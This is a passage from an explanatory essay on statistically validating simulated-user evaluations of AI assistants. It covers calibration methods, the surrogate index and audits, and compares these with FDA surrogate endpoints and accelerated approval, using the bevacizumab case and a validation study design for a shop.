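which is 0.10 for 100 human tests and 0.24 for 20. Success and failure aren't normally distributed, but Mani and colleagues suggest a similar formula as a rule of thumb. The possible loss is small in any case. If the simulation is completely uninformative, a version that estimates the weight on one half of the human sample and applies it to the other has a variance 2 percent higher than the human tests alone when there are 100 of them, and 11 percent higher when there are 20.

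A more serious problem with small samples is that the confidence interval will be too narrow if the developer uses the same human tests to choose the weight and to calculate the interval. When Mani and colleagues tried this on data about protein structures with 20 labelled examples, their 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 87 percent of the time. Splitting the sample, so that each step uses different tests, largely avoids this.

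### How many human tests the simulation saves

According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), when there are many more simulated tests than human ones, using the best weight multiplies the number of human tests needed for a given precision by about 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between simulated and human scores. A correlation of 0.7 reduces 100 human tests to about 51, while a correlation of 0.3 reduces them only to about 91.

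Even a perfect simulator's results may not correlate highly with human results, because the same task can succeed with one person and fail with the next. If people succeed 90 percent of the time at half of the tasks and 30 percent of the time at the other half, the results of two different people attempting each task will correlate at only 0.375. A simulated user that behaved exactly like a randomly chosen person would have the same correlation with human results, which would reduce the number of human tests needed from 100 to 86.

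The savings also look smaller when the developer wants to compare two assistants. If each corrected score has a standard error of 3.8 points and the two human samples are separate, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 5.4 points. One assistant would have to lead by more than 10 points for the developer to be reasonably confident that it was better. Samples for particular groups of users are smaller still. If 10 of the 100 people are beginners, the human success rate among beginners has a standard error of about 15 points, and a correction based on the average of all 100 may be wrong for them.

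### From checking one assistant to predicting the next

Testing every version of an assistant with paid participants takes time, so developers would like to use what they learned from earlier versions. However, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that past agreement between simulated and human results can't rule out systematic bias in a new study. They find that treating the two as interchangeable because they agreed in the past is widespread in behavioural research, where language models stand in for participants in experiments.

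Their example comes from Cui and colleagues, who used language models to repeat 156 experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects. But where the original studies had found no significant effect, the models produced one in up to 83 percent of cases. A researcher who checked only the effects that were significant in the original studies would have thought the models reliable.

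Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration, which combines simulated results with human data and adjusts for the differences between them. They caution that the gain in precision may be modest because people's behaviour varies so much. The difference correction is one form of calibration. Other forms estimate a general relationship between simulated and human results, which a developer can try to apply to a new assistant.

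### The surrogate index

Economists had already developed a method for using such a relationship. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes how to estimate the long-term effects of policies such as job training without waiting years for the results. The method uses an experiment that records who got the training and their short-term outcomes. It also uses a separate data set that records short-term and long-term outcomes for other people, but not whether they got any training. Researchers use the second data set to learn to predict the long-term outcome from several short-term ones. They then calculate this prediction, called the surrogate index, for everyone in the experiment and compare the trained group's average with the other group's.

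Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training experiment that followed people at four California sites for nine years. They set aside the long-term results from Riverside and learned the index from the other three sites. They could then closely estimate the programme's nine-year effect in Riverside from just the first year and a half of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments.

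They combine several short-term outcomes because it is easier to improve one of them without improving the final outcome than to do the same with all of them. Clicks on an informative advertisement, for example, may predict purchases, but clickbait gets clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website makes the prediction more accurate. A developer could similarly combine the simulated success rate with a count of how often the assistant corrected a customer's false belief.

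Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, checked the method on 200 Netflix A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions of a product. They used 14 days of data to predict the results after 63 days. The predicted and actual results agreed on statistical significance about 95 percent of the time. But the index identified only 65 to 79 percent of the tests whose 63-day results would have justified a launch. These predictions had an advantage over simulated users because the early and late measurements came from the same people.

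### Surrogacy and comparability for model outputs

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, by Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren of Spotify (2026), adapts the surrogate index to experiments in which a language model replaces people. As before, *Z* is the assistant, *S* is the simulated result and *T* is the human outcome. *X* is anything known beforehand, such as the type of task or the user's experience. The developer observes all four in the human sample but has no *T* in the new test.

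The calibration function is the average human outcome for each combination of simulated result and background information, estimated from the human sample:

$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[T \mid S = s, X = x]$$

Two assumptions allow the developer to use it in the new test:

- *Surrogacy*: once we know *S* and *X*, knowing which assistant the person used doesn't help predict *T*. This is Prentice's independence condition with background information added.
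- *Comparability*: the relationship between *T* and the pair *S* and *X* is the same in the new test as in the human sample. The human sample must also cover the values of *S* and *X* that occur in the new test.

To see how the assumptions lead to a prediction, start with the average human outcome for assistant *z*. We can calculate it by averaging within each combination of *S* and *X* and then averaging over the combinations:

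$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid Z = z] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[T \mid S, X, Z = z] \,\big|\, Z = z\,\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu(S, X) \mid Z = z\big]$$

In the second step, surrogacy removes *Z* from the inner average, and comparability lets us replace that average with the calibration function from the human sample. Everything on the right is now available from simulated conversations. The predicted effect of switching from the old assistant (*Z* = 0) to the new one (*Z* = 1) is the difference between the two averages:

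$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[\mu(S, X) \mid Z = 1] - \mathbb{E}[\mu(S, X) \mid Z = 0]$$

In practice, the developer runs each assistant with simulated users, converts every simulated result into a predicted human one, and takes the average for each assistant. A shop might have learned the following calibration function from earlier human tests:

| Type of task | People succeed if the simulated user succeeds | People succeed if the simulated user fails |
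|---|---|---|
| Simple | 80% | 40% |
| Complex | 50% | 20% |

Half of the shop's tasks are simple and half are complex. With the old assistant, simulated users succeed at 70 percent of simple tasks and 50 percent of complex ones. With the new assistant, they succeed at 90 and 70 percent. For simple tasks with the new assistant, the predicted human success rate is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76 percent. The same calculation gives 41 percent for complex tasks, so the average is 58.5 percent, compared with 51.5 percent for the old assistant. The predicted human gain is therefore 7 points, while the simulated gain is 20.

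The method works in this example if both assumptions hold, even though the simulated users behave quite differently from people. Surrogacy would fail if the new assistant were more agreeable than the old one and, as a result, only 60 percent of people, rather than 80, succeeded on simple tasks where the simulated user had succeeded. Comparability would fail if the earlier human tests involved regular customers and the new assistant were meant for first-time visitors who find the same tasks harder. It can also fail when the customers stay the same: Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* warns that a calibration function learned today may be wrong in six months, because companies update and replace their models.

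Persson and colleagues tested each assumption by breaking it in computer simulations. In both cases, the error in the predicted effect grew in proportion to the size of the violation, and more data would not have reduced that error.

### Surrogacy without a causal path

Persson and colleagues describe surrogacy as the model's output "fully mediating" the treatment's effect on people. A simulated result doesn't cause a human one, but the mathematics requires only the statistical condition, which could hold if simulated conversations bring out every fault that affects people.

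*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that a causal path is also not enough for statistical surrogacy. Suppose a tutor improves students' final exam results only by improving their scores on a practice test, and motivated students do better on both tests. Among students with the same practice score, those who had the tutor are probably less motivated on average, because they needed help to reach that score. They will do worse on the final exam, so knowing who had the tutor still helps to predict the result, and surrogacy fails even though the tutor's whole effect goes through the practice score.

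To find out whether surrogacy holds, the developer therefore has to compare people's results with different assistants when the simulated result is the same. An explanation of how the simulator works can't settle the question.

### Averaging several simulated runs

A language model's output varies from run to run, so a single simulated result is partly luck. Persson and colleagues show that this makes the calibration function too flat, for the same reason that random errors flatten the line through a set of clinical trials. If simulated successes are often due to luck, they will seem to be weak predictors of people's success, and the function will predict too small a difference between two assistants.

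When the relationship is a straight line, the estimated effect shrinks by the factor

$$R = \frac{V}{V + \sigma^2 / K}$$

where *V* is the variance of the model's average output for different inputs (after accounting for *X*), σ² is the variance between runs on the same input, and *K* is the number of runs averaged. If *V* and σ² are equal, a single run gives half the true effect, and an average of ten runs gives 91 percent of it. Persson and colleagues tried an extreme case with a true effect of 0.30 and very noisy output. One run per input gave an estimate of about 0.02, and 200 runs gave about 0.28. They expect five to ten runs to be enough in many applications.

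Averaging also reduces the number of human tests required for the weighted correction. For the tasks at which people succeed 90 or 30 percent of the time, averaging ten runs by a perfect simulator raises the correlation with a single person's result from 0.375 to 0.57. The developer then needs 68 human tests instead of 86 to match the precision of 100 human tests without the simulator.

Running more simulations doesn't remove an error that every run shares, such as the simulated customer always mentioning both items in the first message.

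### The test on Upworthy headlines

Persson and colleagues tested their method on data from Upworthy, a website that ran thousands of experiments between 2013 and 2015 to find which headlines attracted the most clicks. Each visitor was randomly shown one of several headlines for the same article. The researchers selected 417 experiments that compared a headline phrased as a question with one that wasn't. They asked GPT-4o-mini to predict each headline's click rate among typical Upworthy readers, and averaged ten predictions. They also asked the model to complete headlines from the first four words, and found little sign that it had memorised them.

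Question headlines lowered the click rate among real visitors by 0.116 percentage points. The table compares this with the estimates from the model's predictions, before and after calibration. The last column gives each estimate's distance from the human result in standard errors, where a value above about 2 is statistically significant.

| | Effect on click rate (percentage points) | Share of human effect | Distance from human result |
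|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | −0.116 | 100% | – |
| Raw predictions | −0.045 | 39% | 2.7 |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% | 2.3 |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% | 1.2 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% | 1.4 |

The last two methods combine many decision trees and can fit curved relationships. Their best estimates still miss about a third of the human effect. Persson and colleagues conclude that these methods close the gap, because the remaining difference could be due to chance. But the data are also compatible with a correction that leaves a substantial part of the bias.

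Persson and colleagues suggest that noise in the predictions explains why the raw estimate was too small. Random noise flattens a calibration function but doesn't shrink the difference between two raw averages, so it seems more likely that the model underestimated how much question headlines put readers off. Hullman and colleagues cite two large comparisons, covering 156 and 70 experiments, in which language models instead overestimated human effects. Multiplying every simulated effect by a fixed number would therefore make some of them less accurate.

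The researchers also ran what they call a falsification test of surrogacy. If the calibration function is right, its predictions should match the human results on average, for each treatment, in data not used to fit it. They fitted the function on the first 80 percent of the experiments and checked its average error on the last 20 percent (84 experiments). Linear calibration failed, with an average error of 0.20 percentage points, or 3.8 standard errors. The random forest and the boosted trees passed, with average errors of 0.08 and 0.07 points, small enough to be due to chance.

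Passing is weak evidence, just as it is for Prentice's independence condition. An error of 0.07 points is more than half the effect the researchers were trying to measure, although it does no harm if it is the same for both kinds of headline. Persson and colleagues also stress that a function can pass on old treatments and fail on a new one. They demonstrate this with a simulated treatment that affects people in a way the model's output doesn't capture. The true effect was 0.72, and the prediction was 0.14 too low.

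They also derive a limit on how much the predicted effect can change when the new test covers different inputs from the human sample. For the early and late headlines, this limit was 3.3 on a scale where two effects can't differ by more than 2, so it ruled nothing out. But the actual error was at most 0.013 percentage points, probably because much of the change over time affected both kinds of headline equally.

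A headline experiment is far simpler than a conversation with an assistant, because the reader sees one line of text and either clicks or doesn't. In a conversation, each reply changes what the user writes next, so a small difference between simulated and real users in the first message can make the conversation end very differently. GPT-4o-mini also forecast the click rate of a whole audience, which may be easier than simulating an individual reader. The calibration functions were fitted to other experiments with question headlines, but a developer with a new kind of assistant has no earlier examples of it to use. Spotify calls the headlines a near-ideal case and says there is no evidence that the assumptions hold across the range of changes a company makes to its products.

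### Auditing the calibration for each assistant

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose checking the calibration function on every new assistant instead of assuming it still holds. Their method corrects scores from a cheap AI judge rather than from simulated users, but the statistical problem is the same. The developer learns a calibration function from one assistant, then collects a small number of trusted scores for each new assistant. If the average difference between the trusted scores and the function's predictions is close to zero, the function passes the audit. Otherwise the developer has to learn a new function or report no score for that assistant.

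They tested this with 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. They compared five policies, each a model with a set of instructions. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were an identical copy with a different random seed, the same model with a changed prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy instructed to give confusing, unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge.

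The trusted scores came from GPT-5, not from people. The experiment therefore shows how well a cheap model's scores can be corrected to match those of a more expensive one. Both judges come from OpenAI and may share preferences that people don't have, so the method could work less well with human scores. Landesberg and Narayan say that trusted scores would normally come from people or business results.

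Averaged over many sample sizes, the calibrated scores ordered 94 percent of policy pairs correctly. They ordered 99 percent correctly when all the prompts were used and only 5 percent of them had trusted scores. But the raw scores already ordered 91 percent correctly, and the comparison was fairly easy because four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful policy.

Calibration affected the confidence intervals much more. With raw scores, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value in none of 50 repetitions. This can easily happen when a biased score comes from a large sample. In the difference correction example, the 1,000 simulated tasks alone would give an interval from about 75 to 81 percent, while the corrected estimate is 64 percent. Running more simulated tasks would narrow the interval without moving it closer to the human success rate.

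The intervals were still unreliable after the bias was corrected. When Landesberg and Narayan treated the calibration function as exact, the intervals contained the true value only 15 to 52 percent of the time, because the function was estimated from a small sample. They got close to 95 percent by repeatedly resampling the data, fitting a new function each time, and adding the average remaining error on the trusted scores. This last step applies the difference correction to calibrated scores. These results exclude the unhelpful policy, for which the calibration was known to fail.

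In the audit, the copy, the changed prompt and the larger model all passed. The unhelpful policy failed by a wide margin. The calibration function overestimated that policy's quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the cheap judge gave overly high scores to a kind of answer that the base policy rarely gave. The unhelpful policy still ranked last despite this error. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own answers by 0.065 even after calibration.

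The prompts were the same for every policy, so a change in users or tasks did not cause the failure. A new assistant can invalidate a calibration function just by answering differently, and so can a change in how common good results are. In another experiment, about 51 percent of the cases were positive, but Landesberg and Narayan learned the function from a sample in which only 30 percent were. The corrected estimate was 14 points too low. A developer who fills the human sample with difficult tasks risks the same error unless the analysis accounts for that choice.

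An audit can miss smaller problems. It compares averages, so an assistant that does better than predicted with experienced users and worse with beginners may pass. Landesberg and Narayan recommend between 50 and 200 trusted scores per policy. If the prediction errors in single conversations have a standard deviation of 36 points, as they do in the difference correction at a correlation of 0.7, an audit has an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 14 points with 50 human tests, 7 points with 200, and 5 points with about 400. A shift of 5 points could easily reverse the order of two similar assistants.

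## What a simulated result can justify

How good a simulator has to be depends on the decision. An error of 5 points can change which of two similar assistants a developer picks, but it hardly matters to someone looking for bugs. US drug regulators apply the same idea to surrogate endpoints, and accept some only for provisional decisions.

### Validated and "reasonably likely" surrogates

The FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guidance for drug companies, sorts biomarkers by the strength of the evidence behind them. A validated surrogate is known to predict clinical benefit and can support ordinary approval. Blood pressure qualifies because many different drugs that lower it have also reduced strokes. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has weaker evidence and can support only accelerated approval. For example, if people with sickle cell disease have a rise in haemoglobin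 of more than 1 gram per decilitre after 24 weeks, they will probably feel or function better. Companies can't use any other biomarker as a surrogate for either kind of approval.

The category also depends on the treatment. If a patient with an infection takes a drug that reduces fever, the fall in temperature doesn't show whether the drug affected the infection. The FDA therefore gives more weight to evidence from drugs of the same or a closely related class. It may also require a surrogate to improve by some minimum amount, especially if the drug has serious risks.

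### Accelerated approval

The FDA introduced accelerated approval in 1992, in response to the HIV epidemic, for serious conditions without good treatments. A company has to show in well-controlled trials that its drug improves a surrogate measure that is reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit. It can then sell the drug while a confirmatory trial measures that benefit, and the label must describe the remaining uncertainty. If the trial confirms the benefit, the drug receives ordinary approval. If the trial fails, or the company doesn't pursue it diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval. Under the FDA's guidance, this route isn't available when a confirmatory trial would be infeasible.

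For years many confirmatory trials ran late. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites a 2022 federal report on 104 drugs with incomplete trials. For 35 of those drugs, a trial had missed its original completion date. One difficulty is that fewer patients join a trial once they can get the drug without it.

Congress changed the rules in late 2022. The FDA can now require that a confirmatory trial be underway before it approves a drug, and it must set conditions for the trial, such as enrolment targets, by the day of approval. Companies report progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA can withdraw approval through a faster procedure. According to Clinical Leader (2026), the guidance on these changes was still not final in May 2026.

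Withdrawals had already become more common. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawn cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since then. Most companies agree to withdraw when the FDA asks, and only three have appealed. The first two appeals, over bevacizumab and a drug to prevent preterm birth, took 11 and 30 months. The third, under the new procedure, took seven months.

### Bevacizumab in breast cancer

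Bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, blocks a signal that tumours use to grow blood vessels. Its maker, Genentech, sought approval for its use in advanced breast cancer based on a trial called E2100, which compared the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel with and without bevacizumab. Patients on bevacizumab typically went 5.5 months longer before their cancer progressed, but they did not live significantly longer.

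In December 2007 the FDA's advisers voted 5 to 4 against approval, but the agency approved the drug in February 2008 on condition that two trials already in progress, AVADO and RIBBON1, confirm the benefit. The table combines figures from *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (Pazdur, 2010), a memo by the head of the FDA's cancer drug office, and *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits* (Vitry, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015). The ratios compare patients on bevacizumab with those on chemotherapy alone, and a value below 1 favours bevacizumab.

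| Trial and chemotherapy | Progression or death, hazard ratio | Gain in median time to progression or death | Death, hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2100, paclitaxel | 0.48 | 5.5 months | 0.87 (0.72 to 1.05) |
| AVADO, docetaxel | 0.62 | 0.9 months | 1.00 (0.76 to 1.32) |
| RIBBON1, taxane or anthracycline | 0.64 | 1.2 months | 1.11 (0.86 to 1.43) |
| RIBBON1, capecitabine | 0.69 | 2.9 months | 0.88 (0.69 to 1.13) |

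The drug improved the surrogate in all of these comparisons, though by much less in the later ones. It did not clearly prolong life in any comparison, and no trial showed that it relieved symptoms. Severe or fatal side effects occurred in 37 percent of patients on bevacizumab and 23 percent of the other patients.

Pazdur suggests that the first result may have been too good by chance. The E2100 investigators stopped the trial after 65 percent of the planned events, and an early estimate is more variable than a final one. Doctors and patients also knew who was getting bevacizumab, which may have influenced their judgement of whether a tumour had grown. Genentech argued that bevacizumab worked especially well with paclitaxel, but a later trial of the same combination, *MERiDiAN*, does not support this. *Antiangiogenic therapy in breast cancer* reports that patients in that trial went a median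 of 11.0 months without progression on the combination, compared with 8.8 months on paclitaxel alone.

The advisers voted 12 to 1 against the drug in July 2010, and the FDA proposed withdrawal that December, when about 17,000 women were taking it for breast cancer. Genentech appealed. The FDA received around 450 public submissions, mostly from people who believed bevacizumab had helped them or someone close to them. Some survivors called themselves "super-responders". They may have been right, but all of them had taken chemotherapy too, and nobody could tell how they would have done without bevacizumab. The FDA revoked the approval in November 2011, almost four years after granting it.

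Kaltenboeck and colleagues' interviewees often said the system had worked in this case. It worked because the confirmatory trials were already running when the FDA approved the drug, and because the agency acted on their results. But Genentech could have kept the approval without showing that patients lived longer. According to Pazdur, another gain in progression-free survival as large as the one in E2100 would have been enough.

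### How many approvals rest on weak surrogates

About 60 percent of new drugs approved in the United States over the past 20 years relied on surrogates, according to Bujkiewicz and colleagues, and most surrogates lack strong evidence that they predict benefit. The FDA publishes a list of more than 200 that it has accepted or would accept. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* criticises the list, which companies use to design their trials, for leaving out how good the evidence for each surrogate is.

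*An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* (Elbaz, Haslam and Prasad, 2024) examined 392 US approvals of cancer drugs between 2006 and early 2023. Of these approvals, 78 percent relied on a surrogate. Researchers later tested whether 147 of these drugs improved survival and found that 38 did. Some of the other 109 may still prolong life, because a trial can be too small to show it and patients in the control group often switch to the new drug when their cancer progresses. On the other hand, Elbaz and colleagues counted a drug as successful if any one trial showed longer survival, even if others didn't.

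Many confirmatory trials measure a surrogate again, so they don't establish whether a drug helps patients. In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, 29 of 48 conversions to ordinary approval relied on surrogates. The same study followed 46 accelerated approvals for more than five years and found that 19 had not improved survival or quality of life in confirmatory trials. Outside cancer, AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* reports that ten of 19 conversions relied on surrogates.

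### What waiting costs patients

Without surrogates, patients would have waited longer for some HIV drugs and for imatinib, which transformed the treatment of a form of leukaemia. Merck says that accelerated approval brought its cancer drug pembrolizumab to patients about three years sooner. AJMC's *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* describes a model in which earlier access to cancer drugs gained about 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 years of life, an average of roughly three and a half months each. The total ranged from 148,000 to 368,000 years under different assumptions.

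Surrogates also affect which drugs companies try to develop. A company's patent runs while it tests a drug, so a longer trial leaves less time to sell the drug under patent. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate that getting a cancer drug to market a year sooner raises research investment by 7 to 23 percent. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds Underinvestment in Long-Term Cancer Research* reports an estimate that people diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone lost 890,000 years of life because companies neglected drugs that take long to test. Such estimates depend heavily on modelling, but waiting for proof that a drug extends survival can undoubtedly lead to deaths.

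### Five decisions about an assistant

A developer can similarly match the evidence to the decision. The table lists five common decisions, roughly in order of how good the simulation must be to justify each one.

| Decision | What has to be true | Evidence needed from people |
|---|---|---|
| Find bugs | A real customer could do what the simulated one did | None before fixing the bug |
| Screen design ideas | Good ideas usually score higher than bad ones | Past ideas tested both ways, and occasional tests of rejected ideas |
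| Rank versions | For this kind of change, differences in simulated score predict differences with people | Many earlier versions tested with people, and a direct test if the lead is small |
| Claim a success rate | The corrected score is right for this assistant, its users and the outcome named in the claim | A random check sample with this assistant |
| Release in a high-stakes field | People do better with the assistant than with what they would otherwise use, and serious harm is rare | A randomised comparison of real outcomes, then monitoring after release |

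A developer needs only one conversation to find a bug. The simulated customer Yusuf Rossi lost his thermostat exchange because the assistant acted before asking for all his items, and the transcript makes it clear that a real customer could have the same problem. Successful simulated conversations are much weaker evidence that the assistant serves real customers, who may do things the simulator never does. If 300 simulated conversations go well, the failure rate with that simulator is probably below 1 percent, because a rate of 1 percent would produce at least one failure 95 percent of the time.

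Simulated users can be useful for screening ideas even if the results are often wrong. Suppose a team has 20 ideas, five of which would help real customers, and 80 percent of the good ideas pass the simulation, along with 30 percent of the rest. On average, four good ideas and 4.5 others pass, so the team has to test 8.5 ideas with people instead of 20. It loses one good idea, and won't find out which one unless it also tests some of the rejects. Spotify recommends using language models this way, to filter out weak ideas before experiments with users. The danger is that a certain kind of good idea may consistently fail in simulation, such as having the assistant correct customers' mistakes.

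Zhou and colleagues propose that developers first use simulated users to compare many agents. People then complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard ones, and the developers report whether the ranking and the main conclusions stay the same. Anyone who has used human conversations to improve the simulator should check it against different conversations.

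This is a sensible plan, but the smaller set may have to be quite large. With 100 human conversations per agent, a developer has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in success rates only if it is about 19 percentage points or more. For the same chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 70 percent, the developer needs about 350 conversations per agent, and for 60 and 65 percent, almost 1,500. A smaller study may seem to confirm the simulated ranking only because it is too imprecise to contradict it.

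A claim such as "our assistant resolves 70 percent of requests" is about people, so the developer needs a human check sample to correct the simulated score. The developer also has to say what "resolves" means, since a correct database entry and a satisfied customer are different outcomes. Without human data, the developer can still report that the assistant passed 70 percent of conversations with a named simulator. Zhou and colleagues interpret such a score as evidence that the assistant can handle that simulator's choices about when to share information and how to react to mistakes. Stating this next to the score would warn readers, as the label does on a drug with accelerated approval.

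In medicine, Bean and colleagues found that the public did no better with a chatbot than without one, and they want developers to test assistants with people before release. If the FDA's standards for drugs applied, a developer could release a medical assistant provisionally on simulated evidence, and confirm the benefit later, only if there were a serious unmet need and a confirmatory trial were already underway. Where people can use search engines and health services' websites to decide whether to see a doctor, it is hard to argue that an assistant for that purpose meets an unmet need. The argument is stronger where people have no other source of advice.

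Even a good human trial can miss rare harms. If an assistant seriously misleads one user in 2,000, a trial with 1,000 users has a 61 percent chance of including no such case. Developers in high-stakes fields therefore have to keep looking for harm after release and be ready to withdraw the product.

When a decision depends on past validation, the evidence is weakest for new kinds of change. A shop that has tested 30 wording changes with both simulated and real customers has good reason to trust the simulation on the next wording change, but hardly any reason to trust it on the shop's first assistant that phones customers. Spotify gives new pricing models and new kinds of interface as examples, and points out that replacing a human experiment would also be most useful in these cases.

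### The objection that human studies are too slow

An experiment with users takes weeks, compared with hours for a simulation, and the developer may replace the model before the experiment is finished. Paid participants cost several dollars per conversation and may not resemble the product's customers. Insisting on human tests seems pointless if they are too slow to inform decisions.

Testing first delays the benefit of a better assistant. Suppose a shop has 10,000 customers a day and its new assistant would raise the success rate by 5 percentage points. If half of the customers get the old assistant during a two-week test, the shop has about 3,500 fewer successful conversations than if it had released the new one to everyone. But if the new assistant is 5 points worse and the shop releases it to everyone without a test, it loses 7,000 successful conversations in the same two weeks, and keeps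 losing more until somebody notices. For a small, reversible change that is very likely to help, skipping the test may be reasonable.

Cancer researchers use surrogates because survival can take years to measure. A shop can find out within days or weeks whether a replacement thermostat works, so it has much less to gain from a substitute. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the FDA now prefers clinical endpoints whenever they are feasible and calls surrogates an alternative. Measuring the real outcome is feasible for most customer-service assistants. It is harder for a tutor whose benefit appears in an exam next summer, so a validated early measure would be very useful there.

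People who take part in studies may not represent an assistant's real users. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their participants came from one mostly English-speaking US population and were playing a role. Simulators don't solve this problem, because researchers judge them by comparing them with such participants. A simulator that passes has been shown to resemble only those people. A company with a working product can avoid the problem by randomly assigning its own customers to the old or new assistant.

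Rapid change in assistants weakens both old results from human users and old validations of simulators. A simulator validated on last year's assistants may misjudge this year's. Developers can test the version they are about to release and treat every validation as temporary.

### A validation study for one shop

If the shop wants to know when it can choose between versions of its assistant without testing them on people, it could run a study like the following.

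The study compares 25 new versions of the assistant with the current one. Most are close to it in quality, and they differ in underlying model, instructions, tools and tone, as future versions will. The study includes a few versions trained with the simulator and a few that are too agreeable, because simulated results are most likely to be misleading for these.

The shop randomly assigns 1,000 consenting customers to each new version and 5,000 to the current one, because every comparison includes the current version. Half are first-time customers. The shop compensates anyone who loses money because of a faulty version. It also tests each version with one simulator, keeping the model and prompt the same throughout and drawing the requests from its own records.

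The main outcome is whether the customer's problem is solved two weeks later. The shop asks customers by message and telephones a random sample of those who don't reply, because people with a working thermostat may not bother to answer. It also records the database check, the customer's rating and any losses caused by wrong information.

Before anyone sees the human results, the researchers publish the rule for passing. They will estimate the smallest simulated lead that reliably predicts a real one, and the simulator passes only if that lead is at most 10 points, both overall and for first-time customers. The same limit must hold for kinds of change that the researchers left out when they fitted the relationship between simulated and real leads.

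Suppose the real lead turns out to be half the simulated lead on average, with a prediction error whose standard deviation is 2 points. Ignoring the uncertainty in the fitted line, the lower end of the 95 percent prediction interval is above zero when

$$0.5 \times \text{simulated lead} - 1.96 \times 2 > 0$$

which requires a lead of about 8 points. The simulator passes. From then on, the shop can adopt a version with a simulated lead of 9 points directly, but a version with a lead of 4 points still needs a human test, because its real effect could be anything from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6.

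Publishing the rule in advance makes it harder to relax later. In 2016 the FDA considered eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease in which muscles lack the protein dystrophin. As Kaltenboeck and colleagues report, key FDA staff thought dystrophin would have to reach at least 10 percent of its normal level to make a benefit reasonably likely. In the trials it stayed below 1 percent, and the agency approved the drug anyway. In November 2025 the drug's maker published confirmatory results for two similar drugs, and patients who took them for 96 weeks did not climb stairs significantly better than those on placebo.

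The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the FDA review its surrogate endpoints every year and drop those that fail to predict benefit. Language models change faster than diseases, so the shop's validation should lapse sooner, after six months. It should lapse immediately if the shop changes the simulator's model or prompt, starts selling to a different kind of customer, or introduces a kind of change the study didn't cover. The shop renews the validation by replacing the oldest versions in the study with the newest ones it has tested with customers, so it doesn't have to test all 25 again.
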